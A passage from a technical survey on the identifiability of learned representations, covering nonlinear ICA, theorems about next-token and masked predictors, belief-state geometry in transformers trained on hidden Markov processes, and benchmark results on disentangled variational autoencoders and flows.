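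If the classes differed only in the means of their latents, the covariance would be zero in both classes and the rotation would again go undetected. For this reason, the general result recovers the latents only up to a separate transformation of each, followed by a linear mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues can often remove the linear mixture by excluding distributions in which, roughly speaking, only the mean changes. The latents are then recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each, so the representation is disentangled.

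The latents need to be independent only given the observed variable u. For example, u could be the label of a handwritten digit. Slant and width might be independent among images of the same digit, while sevens are more slanted and narrower than zeros. Slant and width would then be correlated across all digits, but the theorem could still apply. This partly answers the objection that independent latents can't represent correlated factors, as long as u accounts for all of the correlation.

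The original theory assumes that the number of true latents is known. An invertible network has as many latents as the data have dimensions, most of which may be noise. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, extend the theorem to this case. They assume that the informative latents depend on u and that the noise does not. If the latents are normally distributed for each value of u, every true latent zᵢ corresponds to exactly one learned latent wⱼ:

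zᵢ = aᵢwⱼ + bᵢ

The constants aᵢ and bᵢ only change the scale and the zero point. Any leftover latents contain only noise, so counting the other latents gives the number of true factors.

GIN's network is a version of RealNVP that preserves volume because the log-scales in each coupling layer add up to zero. Buchholz and colleagues prove that volume preservation alone doesn't make a model identifiable, and GIN's guarantee comes from the observed labels.

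The theorem also requires u to take at least nk + 1 distinct values, where n is the number of latents and k is the number of ways each latent's distribution can vary. A normal distribution varies in its mean and variance, so k is 2, and the ten classes of handwritten digits are enough for only four latents. Sorrenson and colleagues nevertheless report 22 meaningful latents for digits, an experimental result that the proof does not cover. In an artificial test, their method also worked with three classes where the theorem requires five. They conclude that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

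Like most identifiability results, this one assumes ideal conditions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists those the theory requires for a variational autoencoder: unlimited data, an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the latents given the data, and training that reaches the global optimum. The formulas above are for continuous data, and Khemakhem and colleagues note that discrete data, which would include text, need a separate identifiability theory.

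### Next-token predictors that agree

A next-token predictor isn't trained to make any latents independent, so the theorems about it begin elsewhere. A transformer's last layer produces a vector f(x) for the context x, and the model also stores an output vector g(y) for every token y. The dot product f(x) · g(y) is the token's score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores:

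p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask what two such models must have in common if they give the same probabilities in every context. Suppose a small model represents language and topic by two perpendicular coordinates. The first is +1 for English and −1 for German, and the second is +1 for house and −1 for field, so the context vector for an English text about a house is (1, 1). In a second model, every context vector (a, b) becomes (a + b, b) and every output vector (c, d) becomes (c, d − c), so the context vector for the same text is (2, 1).

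| Next token | Output vector in model 1 | Score | Output vector in model 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Küche | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| tractor | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −2) | 0 |
| Traktor | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1, 0) | −2 |

Both models give *kitchen* a probability of 78%, and they assign the same probability to every other token in every context. In general, multiplying all the context vectors by an invertible matrix M does not change the predictions if the output vectors change to compensate.

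Conversely, the theorem shows that if two models make exactly the same predictions, their context vectors can differ only by an invertible matrix. It assumes that the models have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions. The context vectors must also span the whole space, as must the differences between output vectors (the diversity condition). Marconato and colleagues adapt the theorem's assumptions from earlier work.

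Their own result drops the diversity condition and allows models of different sizes. The matrix then relates only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. Suppose a model adds a third coordinate that records the season, but every output vector has a zero there. The coordinate has no effect on the next-token prediction, so a second model could store the season differently or leave it out.

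The team defines a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that affect its predictions, and shows that it must be the same in any two models that make the same predictions. They also show that certain linear properties hold either in all of these models or in none. For example, suppose a linear probe on one model's context vector can predict how the model would answer if someone appended "Is the text written in English?". If the probe relies only on the parts of the vector that affect predictions, a linear probe can do the same in every model with the same predictions.

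These results compare models with each other and don't assume any latent factors behind the text, so they would apply equally to models of random strings. Trained models also won't satisfy the assumption of equal predictions exactly. Marconato and colleagues point out that some sequences never occur in real text, while a model of this form gives every sequence some probability. Even two very good models can therefore differ from the true distribution and from each other.

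### Recovering concepts from text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the context vector to latent factors. In their model, a set of discrete concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y. The concepts can depend on each other in any way, but the context can affect the next token only through them. The concepts must therefore carry all the information the context gives about the next token. If the context ends in the middle of a word, for example, they must include which letters would finish it.

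The team assumes that the model's predictions are exact and adopts a version of the diversity condition. They conclude that

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket is a list of the log probabilities of every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The last-layer vector is therefore approximately a linear function of what the text reveals about the concepts.

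The theorem implies that if language and topic are independent given the text, the context vector is approximately a language vector plus a topic vector. Suppose the text makes English 90% likely and a house 80% likely, and the two are independent given the text. The probabilities of English-house, English-field, German-house and German-field are then 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. Changing house to field divides the probability by four in either language, which lowers its logarithm by 1.39. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the list of log probabilities is a language part plus a topic part, and multiplying it by A keeps it a sum.

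But the theorem doesn't show that these two vectors lie in different subspaces. A may not be invertible, and it could map both parts to the same line. English-field and German-house might then have the same context vector. In realistic cases A must lose information, because it has a column for every combination of concept values but only as many rows as the model has dimensions. With ten concepts of three values each, A would have 59,049 columns, while the context vector may have only a few thousand entries. So the log probabilities can't in general be computed from the context vector, even though it is a linear function of them.

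The approximation is also open to doubt. It requires that the context and next token together leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts, and that the concept probabilities be almost the same across certain observed tokens. The second condition keeps the error term small, but it also shrinks the main term, because the entries of A come from the same differences between tokens. The error may therefore not be small relative to the main term.

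Liu and colleagues also state an exact version for text that leaves no uncertainty about the concepts. Their proof sets the error term to zero because the correct combination of concepts has probability 1, and log 1 is 0. All the other combinations have probability 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and the proof doesn't deal with these terms.

Their empirical check of the assumptions is also weak. They use 27 linear probes, one for each concept, and rescale the outputs to add up to one. According to the theory, uncertainty should be near zero, but on their measure it was at least 0.75 for 95% of the inputs, so the leading concept rarely had a share above about a quarter. The estimated error bound was small, but partly because it contains the logarithm of the uncertainty, which is near zero when the uncertainty is close to 1.

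Another of their tests gives better evidence for a linear structure. For each of 27 concepts, such as male and female or English and French, they measured the direction in which changing the concept moves a language model's last-layer vector. They then compared each direction with the weights of a probe for every concept. A probe generally matched its own concept's direction much better than the others. The pattern remained when they used separate halves of the data for the directions and the probes and compared the results with a shuffled-label baseline. This supports the conclusion that concepts are linearly readable, whether or not the proof fully explains why.

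### Masked prediction

Some models learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) ask whether a model that does this almost perfectly must have learned the true distribution of whole texts. Their theory addresses how wrong a nearly optimal model can be, which the exact theorems leave out. They don't try to recover latent factors, so the theory gives no transformation between true and learned latents.

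Suppose 70% of a collection of texts are English and 30% are German, but a model has learned equal shares. If every token is hidden, this mistake adds 0.08 nats, a unit of log probability, to the model's loss. If the visible tokens make English 99.9% certain, the model puts it at 99.8%, and the mistake adds only 0.0005 nats. The added loss soon becomes negligible as more context is visible.

Cai and Shi prove that if the visible tokens always nearly determine which of two kinds of text they come from, the extra loss from getting the proportions of the two kinds wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of visible tokens. A model can therefore have nearly the best possible loss but badly wrong proportions. Hiding nearly all the tokens some of the time makes wrong proportions raise the loss noticeably again. A guarantee for every possible data distribution requires training that sometimes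 hides the entire text.

In a small simulation, the predicted time to halve the error in the proportions was about 1.1 billion training steps when 31 of the 63 variables were always visible. When one mask in ten left only a single variable visible, the predicted time fell to 770 steps, and ordinary gradient descent took 776.

Next-token training that scores every token from the first avoids this particular blind spot, because the model must predict the opening of each text from little or no context, and the losses at all positions add up to the loss on the whole text. But most of the information about how common each language is comes from only a few early tokens. More generally, a theorem about optimal predictors may reveal little about a predictor that is very good but not optimal.

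### Whether linear maps preserve separate subspaces

The results leave very different amounts of freedom in the learned representation.

| Result | What the data or predictions determine | Remaining freedom | Disentangled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixtures, at most one normal latent | the true latents | order, sign and scale | yes |
| Conformal mixtures (Buchholz and colleagues) | the true latents | order, sign, shift and a common scale | yes |
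| Unrestricted mixtures (Locatello and colleagues) | only the distribution of the data | infinitely many complete mixtures | not guaranteed |
| Observed auxiliary variable (Khemakhem and colleagues) | the true latents | order and a transformation of each latent; also a linear mixture in some cases | yes, unless the linear mixture remains |
| Normal latents with an auxiliary variable (Sorrenson and colleagues) | the true latents and their number | order, shift and scale | yes |
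| Agreeing next-token predictors (Marconato and colleagues) | the last-layer vectors, relative to another model | any invertible linear map, under the diversity condition | not addressed |
| Concepts behind text (Liu and colleagues) | the last-layer vector, as a function of concept probabilities | a linear map that may lose information | not guaranteed |
| Masked prediction (Cai and Shi) | the distribution of the data, in some cases | no latents involved | not addressed |

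An invertible linear map preserves part of a direct-sum representation. In the language and topic example, the first model represents language along one line and topic along another, and adds the two vectors. The second model does too, since an invertible linear map can't merge two different lines into one. Each factor still shifts the vector by the same amount regardless of the other's value, and linear probes still work.

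The lines are no longer at right angles. In the first model, switching from English to German moves the context vector by (−2, 0), and switching from house to field moves it by (0, −2). In the second model, the same changes move it by (−2, 0) and (−2, −2), which are only 45 degrees apart. Other choices of M would produce almost any angle. Since all these models make identical predictions, accurate prediction alone can't explain why a network's last layer would keep its factors orthogonal. If trained networks do so consistently, something else must cause it, such as their initial weights, the training algorithm or a penalty on large weights.

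The near match that Liu and colleagues found between concepts and probes doesn't establish orthogonality either. In the second model, a probe with weights (1, −1) responds only to language and a probe with weights (0, 1) responds only to topic, even though the two factors' directions are not perpendicular.

By contrast, the result of Marconato and colleagues implies that two models with identical predictions must use the same number of dimensions in the part of the last layer that affects the next token. Storing several factors jointly takes more dimensions than storing them separately, so one model can't store them jointly there while the other stores them separately. The data distribution determines how many dimensions that part needs. Training can lead to either form of storage only in earlier layers, or in directions that don't affect the next token.

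Further analysis might also reverse a linear map. Liu and colleagues suggest linearly unmixing the context vectors as a next step. Linear independent component analysis could do this if A were invertible and the quantities it mixes were independent across texts, with at most one of them normally distributed. But language and topic are often correlated in real text, so the method would face the same difficulty as other models with independent latents.

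Both next-token theorems apply only to the vector from which the model computes its output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't extend to intermediate layers. But researchers often find linear representations of concepts in those layers, and some of these representations weaken or change form before the last layer. An intermediate vector affects the predictions only after further nonlinear processing, so two models with identical predictions could have intermediate vectors that aren't related by any linear map.

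## The representation an ideal next-token predictor needs

A different line of theory about next-token predictors starts from the process that generates the data and derives the information an ideal predictor needs after each token. This gives researchers a specific geometry to look for in a trained network's activations, in earlier layers as well as the last.

### From a hidden process to a predictive vector

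One example is a process with two hidden states, left and right, that emits a 0 or a 1 at every step. From the left state it always emits 1, then stays or moves right with equal probability. From the right state it either emits 0 and moves left, or emits 1 and stays, again with equal probability. An observer sees only a string such as 1101110.

This is a hidden Markov model, a process that emits a visible symbol at each step while its unseen state changes at random. One matrix T(x) for each symbol x describes it completely. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the process, when in state s, emits x and moves to s′. With the left state first, T(0) has the rows (0, 0) and (½, 0), and T(1) has the rows (½, ½) and (0, ½).

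The observer's knowledge is a row vector η with the probability of each hidden state. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new vector:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. This sum is also the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it. If the observer starts from [½, ½] and sees a 0, the numerator is [¼, 0], which becomes [1, 0] after division by its sum. If the observer sees a 1 instead, the numerator is [¼, ½], which becomes [⅓, ⅔].

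Further 1s lead to [¼, ¾], [⅕, ⅘] and so on, while any 0 leads back to [1, 0]. The vector can therefore take infinitely many values, although the process has only two states. Shai and colleagues (2026) call it the predictive vector because it contains all the information the past provides about the future. The strings 0111 and 10111 both lead to [¼, ¾], so every continuation has the same probability after either string. Contexts with similar vectors give similar probabilities. Together the vectors form a shape that anyone who knows the process can calculate before training a network.

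Shai and colleagues work with a broader class, generalised hidden Markov models. Such a model consists of an alphabet of tokens, a latent space of d dimensions, a starting vector η_start and one matrix T(x), which they call an operator, for each token x. The probability of a sequence is

Q(x₁, …, x_ℓ) = η_start T(x₁) T(x₂) ⋯ T(x_ℓ) **1**

and the predictive vector is the product η_start T(x₁) ⋯ T(x_ℓ) divided by this probability. The entries of the matrices may be negative, as long as the sequence probabilities are valid. In the general case, **1** is a fixed vector that the sum of all the operators leaves unchanged. Because of the normalisation, the predictive vectors vary in only d − 1 dimensions.

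With three ordinary hidden states, the vectors lie in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Generalised models allow other shapes, such as the disc of vectors for the Bloch Walk, one of the processes in the 2026 experiments. The Bloch Walk needs only three latent dimensions. A single quantum bit can simulate it, but no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, reports that networks trained on such processes represent the compact vectors, not the infinite-dimensional classical ones.

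Any distribution over token sequences has a description of this kind, though it may need infinitely many dimensions, so applying the framework to text assumes very little. The strong assumption is that the process generating the text splits into small factors.

### Predictive vectors in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens whose predictive vectors form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream of the last layer recovered the fractal. The regression still worked on held-out inputs when it was fitted to only 20% of the inputs, and it failed when the team shuffled which vector belonged to which input. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is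 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Different contexts in this process often lead to the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Linear regression recovered the predictive vectors from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered vectors closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept information that it didn't need to predict the next token.

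Bayesian updating computes each vector from the previous one, but a transformer's attention layers process all positions in parallel. Each position receives a weighted sum of contributions from itself and earlier positions, and in the first layer each contribution depends only on the token at the position it comes from. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives what such a sum can compute. The result is the long-run probabilities of the hidden states plus a separate correction for each token, based on what that token alone reveals about the present state.

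Older tokens give less information about the current hidden state because the state has had time to change. In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so the influence falls to about 17% after three steps. The attention weights of one-layer transformers followed this pattern. If x is above ⅓, the factor is negative and the corrections have to alternate in sign with each step. Attention weights can't be negative, and transformers with one head predicted less well in this case. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

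The two-state process shows why separate corrections are not enough for the full update. The process is equally likely to be in either state one step later, whatever its current state, so a 1 from two steps back gives no information by itself about the present state. But if another 1 follows it, the earlier 1 lowers the probability of the left state from ⅓ to ¼. In the Mess3 transformers, the feed-forward block after the attention layer, which processes each position separately, transformed the summed corrections into the geometry of the full predictive vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues do not explain why gradient descent finds this solution.

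*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to real language. A steered language model wrote documents while a hidden variable moved among eight states arranged in a ring, and a second model trained on the documents. Linear regression recovered the probabilities of the eight states from the second model's residual stream. However, R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how each state constrains the next. After enough text in one state, a model can recognise that state without having learned how the states follow one another. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current state, and a smaller part comes from having learned the hidden process.

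### Two factors in one stream of tokens

Two copies of the two-state process run side by side. At each step, the pair of symbols determines a single visible token: 00 becomes A, 01 becomes B, 10 becomes C and 11 becomes D. Nothing about the token B marks it as a combination of 0 and 1. The pair of processes has four joint states: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.

The tensor product, written ⊗, combines the probabilities of two independent factors into joint probabilities:

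[a, b] ⊗ [c, d] = [ac, ad, bc, bd]

A joint vector of this form is a product state. At the start, both factors have the vector [½, ½], so each of the four joint states has probability ¼. When the token B arrives, its 0 changes the first factor's vector to [1, 0], and its 1 changes the second factor's vector to [⅓, ⅔].

The joint representation is [1, 0] ⊗ [⅓, ⅔] = [⅓, ⅔, 0, 0]. For the direct-sum representation, Shai and colleagues describe each factor by half the difference between the probabilities of its two states, which gives ½ for the first factor and −⅙ for the second. Adding ½ to each number recovers the probability of each factor's left state, 1 and ⅓.

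| Tokens so far | First factor | Second factor | Joint representation | Direct-sum representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | [½, ½] | [½, ½] | [¼, ¼, ¼, ¼] | (0, 0) |
| B | [1, 0] | [⅓, ⅔] | [⅓, ⅔, 0, 0] | (½, −⅙) |
| B, D | [½, ½] | [¼, ¾] | [⅛, ⅜, ⅛, ⅜] | (0, −¼) |

Both forms contain the same information here because every token has an operator that splits into one part per factor. For B, it is T(B) = T₁(0) ⊗ T₂(1). Shai and colleagues call a process with N factors conditionally independent if this holds for every token:

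T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ T_N(x)

In other words, anyone who knows the token can update each factor's state separately.

Their proposition is that under this condition a product state remains a product state after every token. The proof for two factors takes one line, because tensor products multiply part by part:

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂)

The normalising constant is also a product, so each factor can use its own.

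The theorem that follows states that a linear map takes the joint representation to the direct-sum representation without losing information about product states. For example, the map adds the first two joint probabilities to get the probability that the first factor is in the left state. Recovering the joint probabilities requires multiplying the factors' probabilities, so the inverse is not linear.

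In the two-factor example, the possible joint vectors fill a tetrahedron. A vector [a, b, c, d] is a product state only if ad = bc, which defines a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. Two numbers locate a point on this surface, but no plane contains it. For instance, certainty about left-left and certainty about right-right are both product states, but the point halfway between them, [½, 0, 0, ½], is not. The joint representation therefore varies in three linear dimensions even when the factors stay independent. The map flattens the surface into a square, which spans only two dimensions.

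### Factors that influence each other

Conditional independence allows one factor's behaviour to depend on another factor's symbol. For example, suppose the second factor behaves as before when the first emits 1. When the first emits 0, the second factor, if it is in a certain state, emits 0 with probability ¾ instead of ½.

After the token B, the second factor's vector is [⅖, ⅗] instead of [⅓, ⅔]. But the observer can tell from the token which rule applied, so the update still splits into T(B) = T₁(0) ⊗ T₂(1 | 0), where T₂(1 | 0) is the second factor's operator for the symbol 1 when the first factor has emitted 0. The joint vector is [⅖, ⅗, 0, 0], which is still a product state. The same argument works for longer chains, in which each factor depends on the symbols of all the factors before it.

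Across many sequences, the states of such factors may be strongly correlated, as long as no correlation remains once the observer has taken the tokens into account. The latents of *NICE*, by contrast, must be independent across the whole dataset.

The chain depends on the token revealing the first factor's symbol. If the observer saw only the second symbol, say 1, the operator would be T₁(0) ⊗ T₂(1 | 0) + T₁(1) ⊗ T₂(1 | 1), which is generally not a tensor product. An author's language can influence the topic without breaking the condition if the influence passes through visible words. An unstated influence on both, such as the author's intended audience, may break it.

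The starting vector also has to be a product state, and the long-run distribution of a dependent chain usually isn't one. Shai and colleagues argue that conditionally independent updates generally move a correlated vector towards the product states. In the two-factor example this can happen in one step, because a 0 from either factor makes that factor's state certain, which leaves no correlation with the other factor.

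In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) give the general result for networks of transducers, which are hidden Markov models that also receive an input at each step. Each transducer is a module whose visible output can serve as another's input. If the network has no feedback loops, its operator is the tensor product of the modules' operators. They also prove that combining the modules' smallest ideal predictors gives the smallest ideal predictor of the whole, so this division adds no unnecessary states.

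Their main aim is the reverse, to find the modules inside a large process. One of their examples is a model of a Mars rover with a camera, a battery, a heater and changing weather. A set of variables can be split off as a module if the past no longer helps to predict them once one knows the module's present hidden state and its future inputs. The camera images and the rover's position pass this test. Battery voltage fails because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature, and temperature fails because the heater needs the battery, so the two pass only together. A true factor can therefore include several quantities that people would name separately.

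A second test doesn't require access to the hidden states. It checks whether a candidate's past outputs are related to future inputs after accounting for past inputs. If they are, the candidate can't simply be responding to past inputs.

Boyd and colleagues haven't tried either test on data, and both require probabilities over long histories. The resulting modules also may not be unique. A more basic obstacle for language models is that text arrives as a single stream of tokens. The method sorts separate streams, such as images and voltages, into modules, and Boyd and colleagues say it does not divide a single stream into parts.

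### When observations tie the factors together

Shai and colleagues deliberately break conditional independence by adding noise. With probability ε, they replace the true token with a random one, and the observer can't tell which tokens were replaced.

Take the original two-factor process with ε = 0.2, and suppose the first visible token is A, which stands for 00. A true 00 has probability 1/16, so a genuine A appears with probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. The noise picks one of the four tokens at random, so it produces an A with probability 0.2 × ¼, which is also 0.05. The two explanations are equally likely. If the token is genuine, both factors are certainly in the left state. If it is noise, it reveals nothing, and all four joint states still have probability ¼. The average of the two cases is

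[0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125]

Each factor is in the left state with probability 0.75. If the factors were independent, both would be in the right state with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The correct probability is 0.125, twice as high, because if the first factor is in the right state, the A must have been noise, and the second factor's probability of being in the left state then falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

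This vector and the product state [0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625] have the same direct-sum representation, (0.25, 0.25), so the representation loses the link between the factors. Shai and colleagues show that this product state is the closest one to the true vector by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A predictor that treats the factors as independent can therefore do no better by that measure, but it still gives a second A a probability of 6.25%, when the correct figure is 7.5%.

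The two factors share about 0.05 nats of information, but ignoring it raises the expected next-token loss by only about 0.0025 nats. Training favours keeping information only as far as it improves predictions, so in a case like this it would push a network weakly towards using the extra dimension.

Ordinary words can have a much larger effect than this noise. *Rot* means "red" in German and "decay" in English. Suppose it is nine times as common in English texts about fields as in English texts about houses, and nine times as common in German texts about houses as in German texts about fields. Suppose also that it is equally common in the two languages overall, and that all four combinations of language and topic are equally likely before it appears. After it appears, English-field and German-house each have probability 0.45, and the other two combinations each have 0.05. English and house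 each still have a total probability of 0.5, so the direct-sum representation hasn't changed, even though the word has cut the probability of two combinations from 0.25 to 0.05 each.

For fixed factors such as these, a word keeps the predictor's estimates of language and topic independent only if its frequency in each combination is the product of a number that depends only on the language and a number that depends only on the topic. Many words will violate this condition to some extent. The resulting correlation may not last, because a few more words usually make the language clear, and once the language is certain it can't be correlated with the topic. The theorem doesn't address how closely real text satisfies the condition, which is an empirical question.

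### Mixtures of sources

A training corpus mixes sources such as forum posts, manuals and code, so a model has to infer both which kind of source a text comes from and what is going on within that source. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) analyse processes in which each sequence comes from a single source, fixed at the start.

The operators of such a mixture are block-diagonal: each source has its own block of hidden states, and the probability of moving from one block to another is zero. The predictive vector is a list of the sources' own vectors, each multiplied by the probability of that source:

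η = (w₁η₁, w₂η₂, …, w_Kη_K), where w₁ + w₂ + ⋯ + w_K = 1

For example, suppose a string comes either from the two-state process or from a fair coin, with equal probability. The vector needs three entries, for left, right and coin, and starts as [¼, ¼, ½]. The coin is twice as likely as the two-state process to emit a 0 first, so a first 0 changes the vector to [⅓, 0, ⅔]. A second 0 rules out the two-state process, which never emits two 0s in a row, so the vector becomes [0, 0, 1].

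Factors are all present at once, so the number of joint states is found by multiplying the number of states in each factor. Two three-state factors have nine joint states, which take eight dimensions to store jointly and four to store separately. When the components are alternative sources instead, their numbers of states are added. Two three-state sources have six states in total, so the predictive vector varies in five dimensions.

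Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different settings. A linear map from its residual stream recovered the predictive vectors on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985. The same procedure reached about 0.45 on an untrained network, so some of the fit doesn't depend on training. The predicted shape, two cones that grow and shrink as the evidence shifts between the sources, emerged during training and appeared most cleanly when the initial weights were small.

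Separate subspaces in a network may therefore hold alternative sources instead of simultaneous factors. One way to tell which is to check whether activity in one subspace shrinks as activity in another grows. We would expect this for sources, because their weights must add up to one, but not for factors.

Factors within a source can also be correlated when the source is uncertain. If forum posts are mostly informal and about games, while manuals are mostly formal and about machines, a reader who doesn't yet know the source should treat tone and topic as linked. The link disappears once the source is clear, provided that tone and topic are independent within each source. Ray and colleagues expect models to track the sources and factorise the representation within each one, but their experiment doesn't test this because its sources contain no factors.

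### What the theory leaves to training

The theorem proves that a direct-sum representation is sufficient for ideal prediction when the factors are conditionally independent, but not that a transformer will contain one.

A transformer may not need to hold the predictive vector. A recurrent network carries forward only its current state, so to predict as well as possible it must keep everything relevant to the future in that state. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens for each prediction. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that it therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the past into one summary. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the 2024 paper as showing that transformers with minimal loss must represent the probabilities of the whole future. The 2024 paper itself calls the implication for transformers "much less obvious"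 than for recurrent networks and presents it only as a hypothesis that the experiments support.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden vector as well as the next token. The added objective is meant to make each hidden vector a sufficient summary of the past. But a joint representation is also a sufficient summary, so the objective doesn't specifically require separate factors.

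The predictive vector also doesn't have to be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues (2024) cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly without representing its predictive vectors linearly. Ray and colleagues note that a network could store the probabilities of the sources in one place and each source's vector at full size in another. This would carry the same information in the same number of dimensions, but without the cones. The linear structure in trained networks is therefore an experimental finding about what gradient descent produces.

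Even a network with linearly readable predictive vectors could store them jointly if it had enough dimensions, or store the factors in separate subspaces that aren't orthogonal. The theorem's map makes these subspaces orthogonal, but ideal prediction doesn't require orthogonality here or in the last layer.

Shai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap and propose a conjecture to fill it, the factored world hypothesis. It holds that transformers have an inductive bias towards representing each factor in its own low-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to the others, even when they have room for the joint representation and even when the joint representation would predict better. The claim about worse predictions goes well beyond the theorem, which gives no reason for a network to accept them. Their experiments training small transformers on data with known factors and adjustable noise support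 the hypothesis.

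## Experiments with architectures that impose factors

An architecture designed for independent latents is not guaranteed to find the true factors, but it might still find them in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the same paper as their impossibility theorem, using images with known factors.

### A benchmark of 12,000 models

All six methods in the comparison are variational autoencoders with an extra penalty in the training objective. Some penalties limit how much information the latents can carry. Others directly discourage statistical dependence between latents, or any mismatch between their overall distribution and a factorial prior.

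Every model had ten latents and the same network architecture. The team trained each of the six methods at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, one of which consists of simple shapes that vary in size, position and rotation. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other chance elements of training, for a total of 6 × 6 × 7 × 50 = 12,600 models.

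Each model was then scored on six measures of disentanglement. One measure finds the two latents that carry the most information about a given factor and calculates the difference between the amounts they carry. A large difference means that the factor is encoded mostly in one latent.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

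Researchers could recognise the lucky runs only by using the true factors. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably predict the disentanglement scores. Reusing settings that had worked well on another dataset also helped little. The team took the settings that scored best in one run, trained with them again using a new seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure changed too.

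A variational autoencoder gives each latent a mean and a spread for every image, and training uses a random value drawn from that distribution. Stronger penalties generally made these random values less dependent on each other, as intended. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and the means generally became more dependent. This is possible because noise can hide a correlation. Suppose the means of two latents have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The random values then have a correlation of only 0.09. One method avoided the problem by penalising correlations between the means.

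Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that disentanglement lets later models learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the latents, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Better disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. The researchers advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers over 14,000 models and eight datasets. It confirms these findings and adds that which models count as disentangled sometimes depends on the measure used.

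### What labels add

All six methods learned from images alone. GIN, the volume-preserving flow, also uses a label for each data point, and its results are much better.

Sorrenson and colleagues first tested GIN on artificial data. They used a randomly initialised invertible network to mix two informative latents and eight small noise variables into ten observed variables. Each data point came from one of five labelled clusters. GIN recovered the two informative latents and treated the other eight as noise, as the theory predicts.

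GIN recovered each true factor in a single latent only when the clusters overlapped enough. If they were too far apart, GIN did not link a factor's variation in one cluster to its variation in another, and it split that factor across two or more latents. More data could fix this if the gaps weren't too wide. A learning rate that was too low also caused this splitting, so even a model with an identifiability proof depends on ordinary training choices.

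The team then trained GIN on 240,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the label. Only 22 of the latents visibly affected the images. The eight most important change the whole digit. They control features such as slant, line thickness, height and how bent the digit is, with separate latents for the width of the upper and lower halves. The other 14 are local. One changes only the top-left stroke of a 2, 3 or 7, and another only the lower-right stroke of a 2.

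The true factors of handwriting are unknown, so the team had to judge these latents by eye. Some are not fully separate, and the two width latents also affect slant. GIN also missed at least one real feature, the crossbar on about 5% of the sevens in the data. The team saw no crossbars in the sevens GIN generated, and suggests giving sevens with and without crossbars different labels.

How the network uses the label also matters. In GIN, the label changes only the distribution of the latents. Sorrenson and colleagues describe an earlier invertible network that received the label as an input to its layers. That network also learned meaningful directions from handwritten digits, but they were rotated relative to the latent axes, so no single latent corresponded to slant or width.

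### What flows learn from pixels alone

A flow trained on images without labels learns much cruder structure. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a RealNVP model on pictures of clothing and found that it gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. A model trained on photographs of faces likewise gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. If the latents represented what was in the picture, the unfamiliar content should have lowered the likelihood.

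Plots of the latents show the cause. Each latent corresponds to a position in the image, and the edges of the original picture are still recognisable. For example, a digit 7 is still visible in the latents of a model trained on clothing.

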